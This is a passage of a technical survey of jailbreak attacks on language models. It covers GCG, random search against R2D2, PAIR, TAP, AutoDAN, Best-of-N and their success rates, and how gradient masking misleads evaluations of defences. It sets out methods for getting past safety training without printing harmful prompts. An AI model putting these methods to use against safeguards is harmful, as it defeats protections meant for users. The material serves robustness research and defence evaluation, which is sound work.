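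The ablations also don't show that random search is better than GCG. The paper compares its 100% on Llama 2 with 54% for GCG, but GCG had no template. A fair comparison would run both searches inside the same template. At most, the results show that an attacker with a well-written template and score access didn't need gradients to break these models.

R2D2 is the exception in the table. The standard template worked on only four of the 50 requests (8%), and random search with self-transfer added two more. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular format, a request followed by a suffix. So they switched to an in-context template, which shows the model an example of a harmful answer and prompts it to continue in the same way. That template alone worked on 45 requests, and random search succeeded on the other five.

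This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted for the defence it faces. A person made the adaptation that mattered by choosing a new template. That choice was also specific to R2D2, since the in-context template alone had no success against Llama 2.

Researchers have since used similar searches on newer models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes testing the company's models against planted instructions with a method that adds random tokens to the instruction and measures how likely the attack is to succeed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this method succeeded about as often as TAP on an undefended Gemini 2.0 but usually needed more queries. In *SelfGrader* (2026), however, suffixes from random search added little to existing jailbreaks when the target was a separate model that screens requests.

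### Gradient masking or overfitting

GCG failed against R2D2, while an attack without gradients succeeded. The training may have masked R2D2's gradients, so that GCG can't find the many suffixes that still break the model. But the successful attack also used a different kind of input, so the training may instead have overfitted, removing most of the suffixes that work but leaving the model open to inputs that don't resemble its training examples.

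One way to tell these explanations apart is to remove only the gradient and keep the kind of input the same. The random search with the standard template nearly does this. If masking explained R2D2's resistance, the search should have done well, because it never uses the gradient. But it raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points, while the same procedure took Llama 2 from 0% to 100%. Mazeika and colleagues also tried suffixes that GCG had found on other models, which avoids using R2D2's gradients altogether. These succeeded 61.1% of the time on Zephyr and never on R2D2. Both results count against masking as the main explanation.

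A failed random search is weak evidence that no suffix works. Random swaps also failed on the hard targets in *Claudini*, where gradient attacks made progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that on Gemma 7B, with 1,000 iterations, 60-token suffixes did worse than 25-token ones, even though longer suffixes give the search more tokens to change. So some suffixes may work on R2D2 that neither search could find.

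The evidence for overfitting is more direct. While chatting with R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely whether it could please tell them one. The same change of phrasing got it to answer a harmful request. Most requests in its training data were blunt commands, which R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse. In the *MixAT* tests, it answered only 30.0% of 40 harmless requests written in that style, while Zephyr answered all 40. Some of R2D2's resistance to GCG therefore came from refusing requests phrased like its training data, whether or not they were harmful.

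The model may also have overfitted to the target prefix during training. The first term of the training loss penalises one compliant opening, and the in-context template leads the model to begin its answer differently. The experiments don't separate the effect of the new opening from that of the new input format.

GCG can also fail because the attacker didn't try hard enough. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text brittle, so one failed run proves little. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied models trained never to write the word "purple", a deliberately simple stand-in for harmful output. Adversarial training made these models much harder to attack with GCG, but the attack still succeeded with longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handwritten starting point. The gradients were still useful, and the standard settings would have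 made the defence look better than it was.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) addresses the same problem using copies of the model saved at different points in its training. GCG first attacks an early copy, then uses the best suffix it found as the starting point against the next copy, and so on up to the finished model. If this succeeded on R2D2 where a fresh GCG run fails, it would show that working suffixes had survived the training. A second useful test would compare GCG with gradient-chosen candidates and GCG with random candidates against R2D2, at the same budget and without a template. If the random version did clearly better, that would be good evidence of gradient masking.

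On the evidence so far, overfitting explains R2D2 better than masking does, and results from broader training fit this too. *MixAT* trains on reworded requests and adds small continuous changes to their embeddings. When Zephyr was trained this way, at least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of requests, compared with 77.5% for R2D2, and the model still answered 97.5% of the harmless commands. GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests, more than it did against R2D2, so R2D2 still had the best result on the attack it was trained on. But the main *MixAT* tests used a standard set of attacks, and R2D2 also looked strong on some of those until someone wrote a template specifically for it.

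## Attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language

A person wrote the template that broke R2D2. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, which also appeared in the *HarmBench* results, automate this kind of rewording and keep the prompt readable. None of the three uses gradients, and neither does Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request until one version works.

### An attacker model and a judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It needs text-only access to the target, plus two more models: an attacker that writes prompts and a judge. The attacker's instructions contain the harmful request and one of three approaches to try, which are role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Each round then goes as follows:

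1. The attacker writes a prompt, with a short note on how it improves on the last one.
2. The target answers it, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the answer, and the search stops if it counts as a jailbreak.
4. Otherwise the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and revises.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each up to three rounds long. That allows at most 90 queries, where a query is one prompt sent to the target and one written answer back. They tested 100 requests with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker. Their query counts cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. The last column below adds the failures, assuming that each used all 90 queries:

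| Target | Success rate | Queries per successful request | Queries per jailbreak, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The "twenty queries" in the title therefore applies to easy targets. Even so, 90 queries is far fewer than the 256,000 evaluations GCG used in the same test to reach success rates of 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 2.

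Revising prompts within a conversation seems to matter less than how many new conversations PAIR starts. PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round of a conversation, and longer conversations helped less and less. Past 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker became stuck in a loop. With the role-play instructions alone, PAIR found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, an attack that turns PAIR's separate conversations into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards revisions that are no longer requests for the harmful information, without querying the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten prompts with the highest-scoring answers go on to the next round. The search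 ends when an answer scores 10 or after ten rounds.

On 50 requests, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR against every target. Here the query counts do include failures:

| Target | TAP | Mean queries | PAIR | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

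Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part of TAP in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full attack succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. With only one revision per prompt, the rate fell to 48%, even though they ran that version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Removing only the off-topic check lowered the rate to 72% and raised the average to 55.4 queries. Without the check, off-topic prompts could fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

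### Breeding prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the best of them. AutoDAN ranks prompts by the log-probability of the target prefix, the same quantity GCG optimizes, so it needs score access. (A different attack with the same name does use gradients.)

The search begins with one handwritten jailbreak, which GPT-4 paraphrases many times to create the population. It then works on words and sentences in turn:

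1. Each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it, blended with its score from the previous round. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.
2. After five rounds of word changes, the best tenth of the prompts survive unchanged. The algorithm fills the remaining places by choosing parents, with better prompts more likely to be picked, and swapping sentences between them. Occasionally GPT-4 paraphrases one of the results.

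The attack stops when the target's reply contains no stock refusal phrase, or after 100 iterations.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 requests and had GPT-4 check the answers. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), AutoDAN succeeded 65.6% of the time and GCG 43.1%. The handwritten jailbreak alone succeeded only 3.5% of the time, so most of AutoDAN's success came from its search. Against Vicuna-7B, which is easier to attack, AutoDAN succeeded 91.7% of the time and GCG 87.5%. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request on one GPU, compared with 15 for GCG.

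AutoDAN's prompts also transferred better than GCG's suffixes. By the stock-phrase measure, prompts developed on Llama 2 succeeded 65.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 16.5% for GCG's suffixes. An attacker with text-only access to a target model can therefore still use AutoDAN by developing prompts on a surrogate model.

### Trying again until something works

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. Each iteration takes the original request and randomly changes its characters by scrambling some, switching capitals and adding noise. The target answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer is harmful. That decision is the only feedback the attack needs, and it determines whether to stop or start again from the original request.

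The attack made up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50% within 100 tries, which cost $9, and 89% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% to 50%. These rates include partial answers that contain some relevant information.

The arithmetic is simple if the tries are independent. Let $p$ be the chance that one try succeeds. All $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

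$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ tries on average, so a defence that halves $p$ only doubles the attacker's work. To hold an attacker with 10,000 tries to a 5% chance of success, a developer would have to get $p$ below about one in 195,000. Someone who tests such a model a few hundred times will probably see no failures and learn little about whether it meets that standard.

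The formula requires that repeated tries can produce different answers. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that this variety has to come from the prompt or from the target. If an attacker keeps sending the same prompt to a model that always picks its most likely token, every answer will be the same. The paper recommends counting the distinct answers. It also gives a way to estimate from stored answers how many tries it takes to get a harmful one. If $k$ of $M$ stored answers to a request are harmful, drawing them in random order takes $(M+1)/(k+1)$ draws on average to reach a harmful one. With four harmful answers in 100, that is about 20 draws.

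Most of the variety in Best-of-N comes from the prompt. With 500 tries each, altering the request succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as repeating it unchanged. But when Hughes and colleagues resent the altered prompts that had worked, those prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average. So the attack often succeeds through a lucky combination of prompt and answer, which is enough because the attacker needs the information only once.

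### Why the average follows a power law

For any one request, the formula makes the failure rate fall exponentially. At $p = 1\%$, every additional 100 tries cuts it by 63%. Yet Hughes and colleagues found that success across all their requests rose much more slowly. It roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a\,n^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the failure rate, so each tenfold increase in tries divides the failures by about the same factor.

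*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Requests vary enormously in difficulty, and attacks succeed on the easy ones first. The average then depends on how many very hard requests are left.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding per try on half of all requests, 1% on a quarter, 0.1% on an eighth, and so on. After 100 tries, it has succeeded on nearly all of the first group and 63% of the second, but not on most of the others. The overall failure rate is 65% after ten tries, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in tries, which is a power law with $b = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$, even though each request follows the exponential formula.

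In general, suppose the density of requests with success chance $p$ is close to $C p^{b-1}$ when $p$ is small. For large $n$, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, and the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\, C p^{b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-np}\,p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends on $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up of hard requests. An exception in the data fits the explanation. Llama 3 8B gave way on every request within the budget, so it had no group of extremely hard ones, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

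A developer can use this to estimate how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a distribution of $p$ to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on one try can give the wrong order for many tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes succeeded less often than another attack on the first try, but more often within fifteen tries.

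The power law may be only an approximation. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that extremely hard requests are rarer than the power law implies, which would make $b$ grow with the number of tries. A forecast with a fixed $b$ would then underestimate the success rate of an attacker who makes many tries. Hughes and colleagues' own forecasts were indeed too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. But most of Biroli's experiments added noise directly to the embeddings of small open models, which an attacker with text-only access can't do.

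### What a masked gradient leaves exposed

Masking the gradient by rounding the loss, as in the earlier bowl example, would not change the model's written answers, so PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N would work as before. AutoDAN's scores would become less precise, but it compares the losses of whole prompts and doesn't need the gradient.

These searches can still get too little feedback to guide them. Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN did poorly against Llama 2 with a strong system prompt, and they compared this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which slopes become too small to learn from. If every prompt in the population makes the target prefix about equally unlikely, the algorithm has no basis for choosing which ones to breed from. PAIR has a similar problem when the target refuses every prompt in the same words. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it doesn't use failed attempts to choose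 later ones, but if each try succeeds with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ tries on average, which can be a large number.

PAIR or TAP can expose a weak defence without showing that it masks gradients. Both search a different set of inputs from GCG, so a defence can also fail against them because it overfits to GCG's inputs, as R2D2 probably did.

### More information from each query

PAIR's judge gives a yes or no, so an answer that almost complied counts the same as a flat refusal. The attacker can read the answer and notice the difference, but the search procedure can't use it. In October 2026 Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, tested an attack built around a more informative judge. This judge estimates the probability that the answer engages with the harmful request, $P_{\text{engage}}$, and grades how specific the content is on a scale from 0 to 1, $S$.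 The score is their product:

$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S$$

An answer that clearly agrees to help but contains almost nothing, with $P_{\text{engage}} = 0.9$ and $S = 0.1$, scores 0.09. A hesitant answer with real detail, with $P_{\text{engage}} = 0.6$ and $S = 0.7$, scores 0.42, so it is the better one to build on. The judge also grades relevance and completeness, and the attacker model receives all the grades.

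The attack runs six conversations in parallel. If an answer engages with the request and beats that conversation's best score, the attacker tries to improve the answer's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise, it switches to another approach. Once the attacker has tried every approach in a conversation, it restarts that conversation from the best point reached in any of the six.

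Tan and colleagues gave each attack ten queries per request and measured success with a separate judge. On 100 requests, these were the results:

| Attack | Average of five open models | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58.8% | 39% | 22% | 2% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 67% | 62% | 15% |
| Tan and colleagues' attack | 84.4% | 78% | 66% | 19% |

The gain over TAP is clear on the open models, but on Gemini and Claude it is four requests out of 100, which could be chance. The new attack differs from TAP in both its search rules and its judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much the richer feedback contributed. On the open models, increasing the budget from ten queries to 40 raised the average only from 84.4% to 86.8%.

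An attacker can also use fewer queries by learning which existing jailbreaks work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm tries several known jailbreaks and shifts towards those that succeed. In a test on 15 models, the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left the 10 worst. The better bandit algorithms still succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

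### Reluctant attackers, unreliable judges and resistant targets

PAIR and TAP depend on a model that is willing to write jailbreaks, and safety training can make a capable model refuse. When Chao and colleagues replaced Mixtral with GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker, success on Vicuna fell from 88% to 69%. Vicuna, a much smaller model, reached 78% as the attacker. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which adapts TAP to plant instructions for AI agents, also reports refusals by attacker models, though more capable attackers generally did better. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly twice GCG's rate.

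A weaker attacker model also lowers success rates. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on a Qwen model, replacing Mixtral with Vicuna-13B as the attacker cut TAP's success rate from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. Their own attack fell only from 86% to 78%, perhaps because its rules determine more of the strategy. A published success rate for PAIR or TAP therefore applies to a particular pair of attacker and target models, and a better attacker could raise it without any change to the target. Some later attacks also train the attacker's weights.

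The judge's errors matter more here than in a suffix search because its verdicts also steer the attack. The search stops too early if the judge accepts an empty answer, and it keeps revising a prompt that already worked if the judge misses a real jailbreak. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 both to guide TAP and to measure its success, so GPT-4's mistakes could have inflated the success rate, though the researchers' own ratings of the answers gave similar results.

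One weakness of AutoDAN is that it starts from a handwritten jailbreak, so its prompts keep patterns that defences can recognise. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks and found that even small defence models caught the prompts of attacks like AutoDAN.

All of the rewriting attacks do badly against some targets. PAIR and TAP almost never succeeded on Llama 2 in their original tests, though random search inside a template later broke it. In the prompt injection study, TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Tan and colleagues' attack had a 31% success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, even with 40 queries. A more persistent attacker could exceed these rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than 1% of requests when asked once, but more than 75% within 10,000 tries.

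## How gradient masking failed in image classifiers

Gradient masking has misled researchers so often with image classifiers that they suspect it when a gradient attack fails. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Each defence's designers argued that it withstood attackers with white-box access. Seven of the defences relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly while keeping to the designers' rules for attackers.

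An image attacker raises a classifier's loss by changing the pixels slightly, until the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak attacker tries to lower the loss, but the search problem is the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit on the change to each pixel is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers measure a defence by its accuracy under attack, which is the share of images the defended classifier still labels correctly.

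### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from the design of the defence. They found three kinds.

A defence shatters gradients when it makes them nonexistent or incorrect. One such defence, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. For example, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, which makes the gradient zero.

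The remedy is to replace the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in, but only when computing the gradient. The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get its true output, then works backwards as if the step had been smooth. Many defences clean up an image with some function $g$ that changes it very little, so the stand-in can be a function that does nothing at all. If $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current image, then

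$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the earlier bowl example, where rounding turned the loss into a staircase, the attacker would read each loss from the staircase but take the slope from the smooth bowl.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that act at random, such as one that resizes and pads each image by a random amount before classifying it. Suppose the true slope is −2 but randomness adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. A single measurement gives −12 or +8, so it points the wrong way half the time. The average of 100 measurements points the wrong way only about 2% of the time. Averaging over the randomness is therefore the remedy. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. For a random transformation $t$,

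$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t\,[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If a defence runs 50 rounds and each halves the gradient, the gradient shrinks to about $10^{-15}$ of its original size. If each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million.

An attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through a long chain of steps by reparameterising, which means searching over a different variable. Defense-GAN uses many steps of gradient descent to look for the closest image that a generator network $G$ can produce, then classifies that image instead of the original. Athalye and colleagues wrote the image as $x = G(z)$ and searched over the generator's input, $z$. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, so the attacker can skip those descent steps and differentiate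 through the generator once.

This attack would always work if Defense-GAN found the closest image exactly, but Defense-GAN only approximates it, and the errors made the attack fail. A second attack, which replaced that search with a smooth approximation, succeeded 45% of the time, so Athalye and colleagues count the defence as only partly broken.

For four of the other defences, the results were clearer:

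| Defence | Masking | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

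The two defences that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers claimed, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Adding masking to adversarial training made it less effective. A version of thermometer encoding trained on its designers' own attacks had a reported accuracy of 80%. Its accuracy fell to 30% under the new attack, below the 47% from adversarial training without the encoding. The designers' attack was too weak to teach the model to resist a stronger one.

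### A similar failure in 2024

The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Classifiers at different layers of the network then vote on the label, using a rule called CrossMax. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack, a standard package of image attacks. They also showed that attacks on the model produced recognisable features, such as cat-like shapes when the target label was "cat". Researchers had seen such features in robust models, so they seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

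*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plots the loss around an image and finds a surface covered in large spikes. Turning off the defense's randomness makes the surface much smoother. Averaging over many runs also removes the large spikes, but small ones remain.

The researchers then checked whether the original attack was strong enough to trust. They retrained the model's last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have a nearby image with a different label. The attack found such an image only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

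Researchers built a stronger attack in stages and measured accuracy on 100 images from each of two datasets. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, run on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
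| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from making a copy of the model with a simple average in place of CrossMax, finding images that fooled the copy, and using them on the real model. None of these techniques was new. An earlier version of the evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the limit, so attack results also need checking.

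### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** An attacker with the weights can run any attack that an attacker without them can. If the gradient attack does worse, it is missing something.
- **Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An attack that rechecks the slope after each small step should do better than one that takes a single large step, unless it gets stuck.
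- **Random search finds what gradients miss.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit shouldn't fool a classifier that a gradient attack can't.
- **Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success.** An attacker with no limit could turn every image plain grey, so any failure is the attack's fault.

The first sign of gradient masking in thermometer encoding appeared in its designers' tests. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different model.

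Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several attacks on the same set of models, and the results show how masked and unmasked models differ. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Single-step gradient attack | Iterative gradient attack | Black-box attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on iterative attacks | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
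| Trained on single-step attacks | 73.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The model trained on iterative attacks has fairly similar accuracy in every column, as a partly robust model should. The model in the third row resists only the attack it was trained on. When Gomes followed the gradient away from an image in masked models like this one, the loss rose sharply and then fell, so one large step overshot the peak. Gomes therefore treats a large gap in accuracy between single-step and stronger attacks as another sign of masking.

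The signs can also fail to reveal masking. In Gomes's tests on Adversarial Interpolation, the black-box attack beat the iterative one by only half a percentage point, even though AutoAttack cut the accuracy to 39.0%. A clearer sign was that an unlimited attack still left 4% of images correctly labelled.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, studied label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be less certain of the right answer. In a model trained on single-step attacks, increasing the smoothing raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 0% to about 75%. Published defences that used heavy smoothing generally passed the 2018 checks, but a stronger attack removed much of their apparent robustness.

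Masking can also arise by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) found it in models trained with added noise to protect people's data. On one small network trained with heavy noise, an iterative attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. Earlier researchers had taken similar results as evidence that this kind of training improved robustness.

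### Applying the signs to text

These checks work well for images because gradient attacks on images are normally very strong. Gomes's iterative attack fooled the undefended classifiers every time, so any failure needed an explanation. But gradient attacks on text often fail even when nobody has tried to hide the gradient.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) compares attacks that use text with attacks that use images. Two older text attacks, which could choose up to 30 tokens, made Vicuna write a given toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. The researchers then attacked Mini GPT-4, a model built on Vicuna that also accepts images. They succeeded every time by changing the pixels, which they could adjust almost continuously.

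A black-box attack that beats GCG is weak evidence of masking. *Position* (2025), an essay on attacks against language models, describes searches over text as "close to random search" and notes that the best attacks often come from people. Black-box attacks like PAIR also search a different set of inputs than GCG does. In the image tests, gradient-based and black-box attacks usually had to stay within the same small distance of the original picture, so the comparison was fairer.

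Random search is a more useful test for gradient masking if it differs from GCG only in how it chooses candidates. Even then, a tie between the two is weak evidence of masking. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, random candidates did at least as well as gradient-chosen ones on a Qwen model, with no sign of masking. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, found the same in tests modelled on the evaluations of two prompt injection defences, SecAlign and StruQ. Across 50 examples, the average difference in the best loss was close to zero. Either version could win a single run by a wide margin, but the gaps shrank when the researchers averaged several runs with different starting suffixes.

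Comparing single-step with iterative attacks has no good equivalent for GCG, because one GCG step changes only one token out of 20. That will rarely be enough to jailbreak a model, whether or not its gradients are useful.

The unlimited attack has an equivalent for language models, in which a researcher with white-box access stops requiring real tokens and adjusts the embeddings freely. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses this as a sanity check on circuit breakers, a defence that had seemed to resist such attacks. Simple changes, including a different optimiser and starting point, raised the success rate from under 16% to 100%, which showed that the original test had used a poor attack. This check can expose a poor gradient attack, but it doesn't prove that any string of real tokens would work.

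### Four explanations when GCG fails

If GCG fails on a language model, the cause could be masked gradients, a weak search over tokens, the wrong target prefix, real robustness, or some combination of these.

The best evidence of masked gradients would be a random version of GCG that clearly beats the gradient version on the defended model but not on the undefended one, with the same loss, budget and kind of input. If replacing the defense with a smooth approximation restored GCG's success, that would also point to masking.

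The comparison with the undefended model matters because Li and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's gradient is unreliable even without a defence. A researcher who checked the gradient only after adding a defence might wrongly blame the defence for the unreliability.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report a result that looks more like masking. They attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that blocks improbable text. With 100 steps and up to 512 candidates per step, a search without gradients succeeded 88.0% of the time, and adding gradient-based selection cut this to 42.7%. They removed the gradient because practical defences often contain steps that an attacker can't differentiate through. The result is only suggestive, because the gradient version's success rate ranged from 4% to 82% across three runs and there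 was no matching test without the filter.

A researcher can test whether an attack's search over tokens is weak by giving it a problem that is known to have a solution. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* does this with GPT-2, a small early language model. The researchers first used brute force to find text that made the model produce an unlikely token, then tried to get the same token with two existing attacks. One attack solved 11.1% of the problems and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. These attacks predate GCG, but the same test would work for it.

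If an attack succeeds more often with a larger budget, that also suggests its search is weak, although a longer suffix gives the attacker more possible solutions too. In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests on a defended model, GCG's success rose from 12.5% to 32.5% when it could use five tokens before the planted instruction in addition to the 20 after it.

A bug in the attack's code can look like a weak search. A string can split into different tokens when the attacker puts it back into a full prompt, so the model no longer receives the suffix the search found. When Chen and colleagues left this problem uncorrected, their success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%. It fell to 8.0% when they optimised against the model without the filter.

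An attack may lower its loss without making the model's answers harmful if the target prefix is a poor objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GCG raised the probability of the target prefix above 60% on a Gemma model, which then completed its answer harmlessly.

A simple check is to write the prefix into the model's reply and let the model continue. If it still gives no harmful answer, a better search for that prefix won't help. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, tried this with the standard prefix and found that models often gave incomplete or sarcastic answers.

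The prefix can also be unnecessarily hard to produce. Llama 3 usually starts an answer with "Here", not "Sure". Zhu and colleagues chose prefixes that each model was more likely to write and that tended to lead to complete answers. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. A similar effect probably explains Sitawarin and colleagues' gain on Llama 2 from adding a single space to the target.

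Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a score based on the model's own answers. If $R(y)$ is a judge's estimate of the probability that answer $y$ is harmful, the attacker looks for the suffix $s$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x,s)}\,[R(y)]$$

This is the overall probability of a harmful answer to request $x$, if the judge is accurate. At each step, the attack estimates this probability from a few answers, then makes the more harmful ones more likely and the others less likely. On 200 requests, it raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B.

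They also tested random candidates on Llama 3. These did worse than candidates chosen using the gradient, so the gradient was somewhat informative. But random candidates selected with the new score still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so the choice of objective mattered more than the gradient for this model.

Gradients can seem useless when an attack optimises a poor objective. After finding that gradients didn't help optimise the usual loss, Pandya and colleagues first optimised how much attention the model paid to the planted instruction, then switched back to the usual loss. They used GCG's gradient-guided search in both phases. With up to 25 tokens, the attack succeeded 57% of the time on a Llama 3 model and 75% of the time on a Mistral model, both defended by SecAlign.

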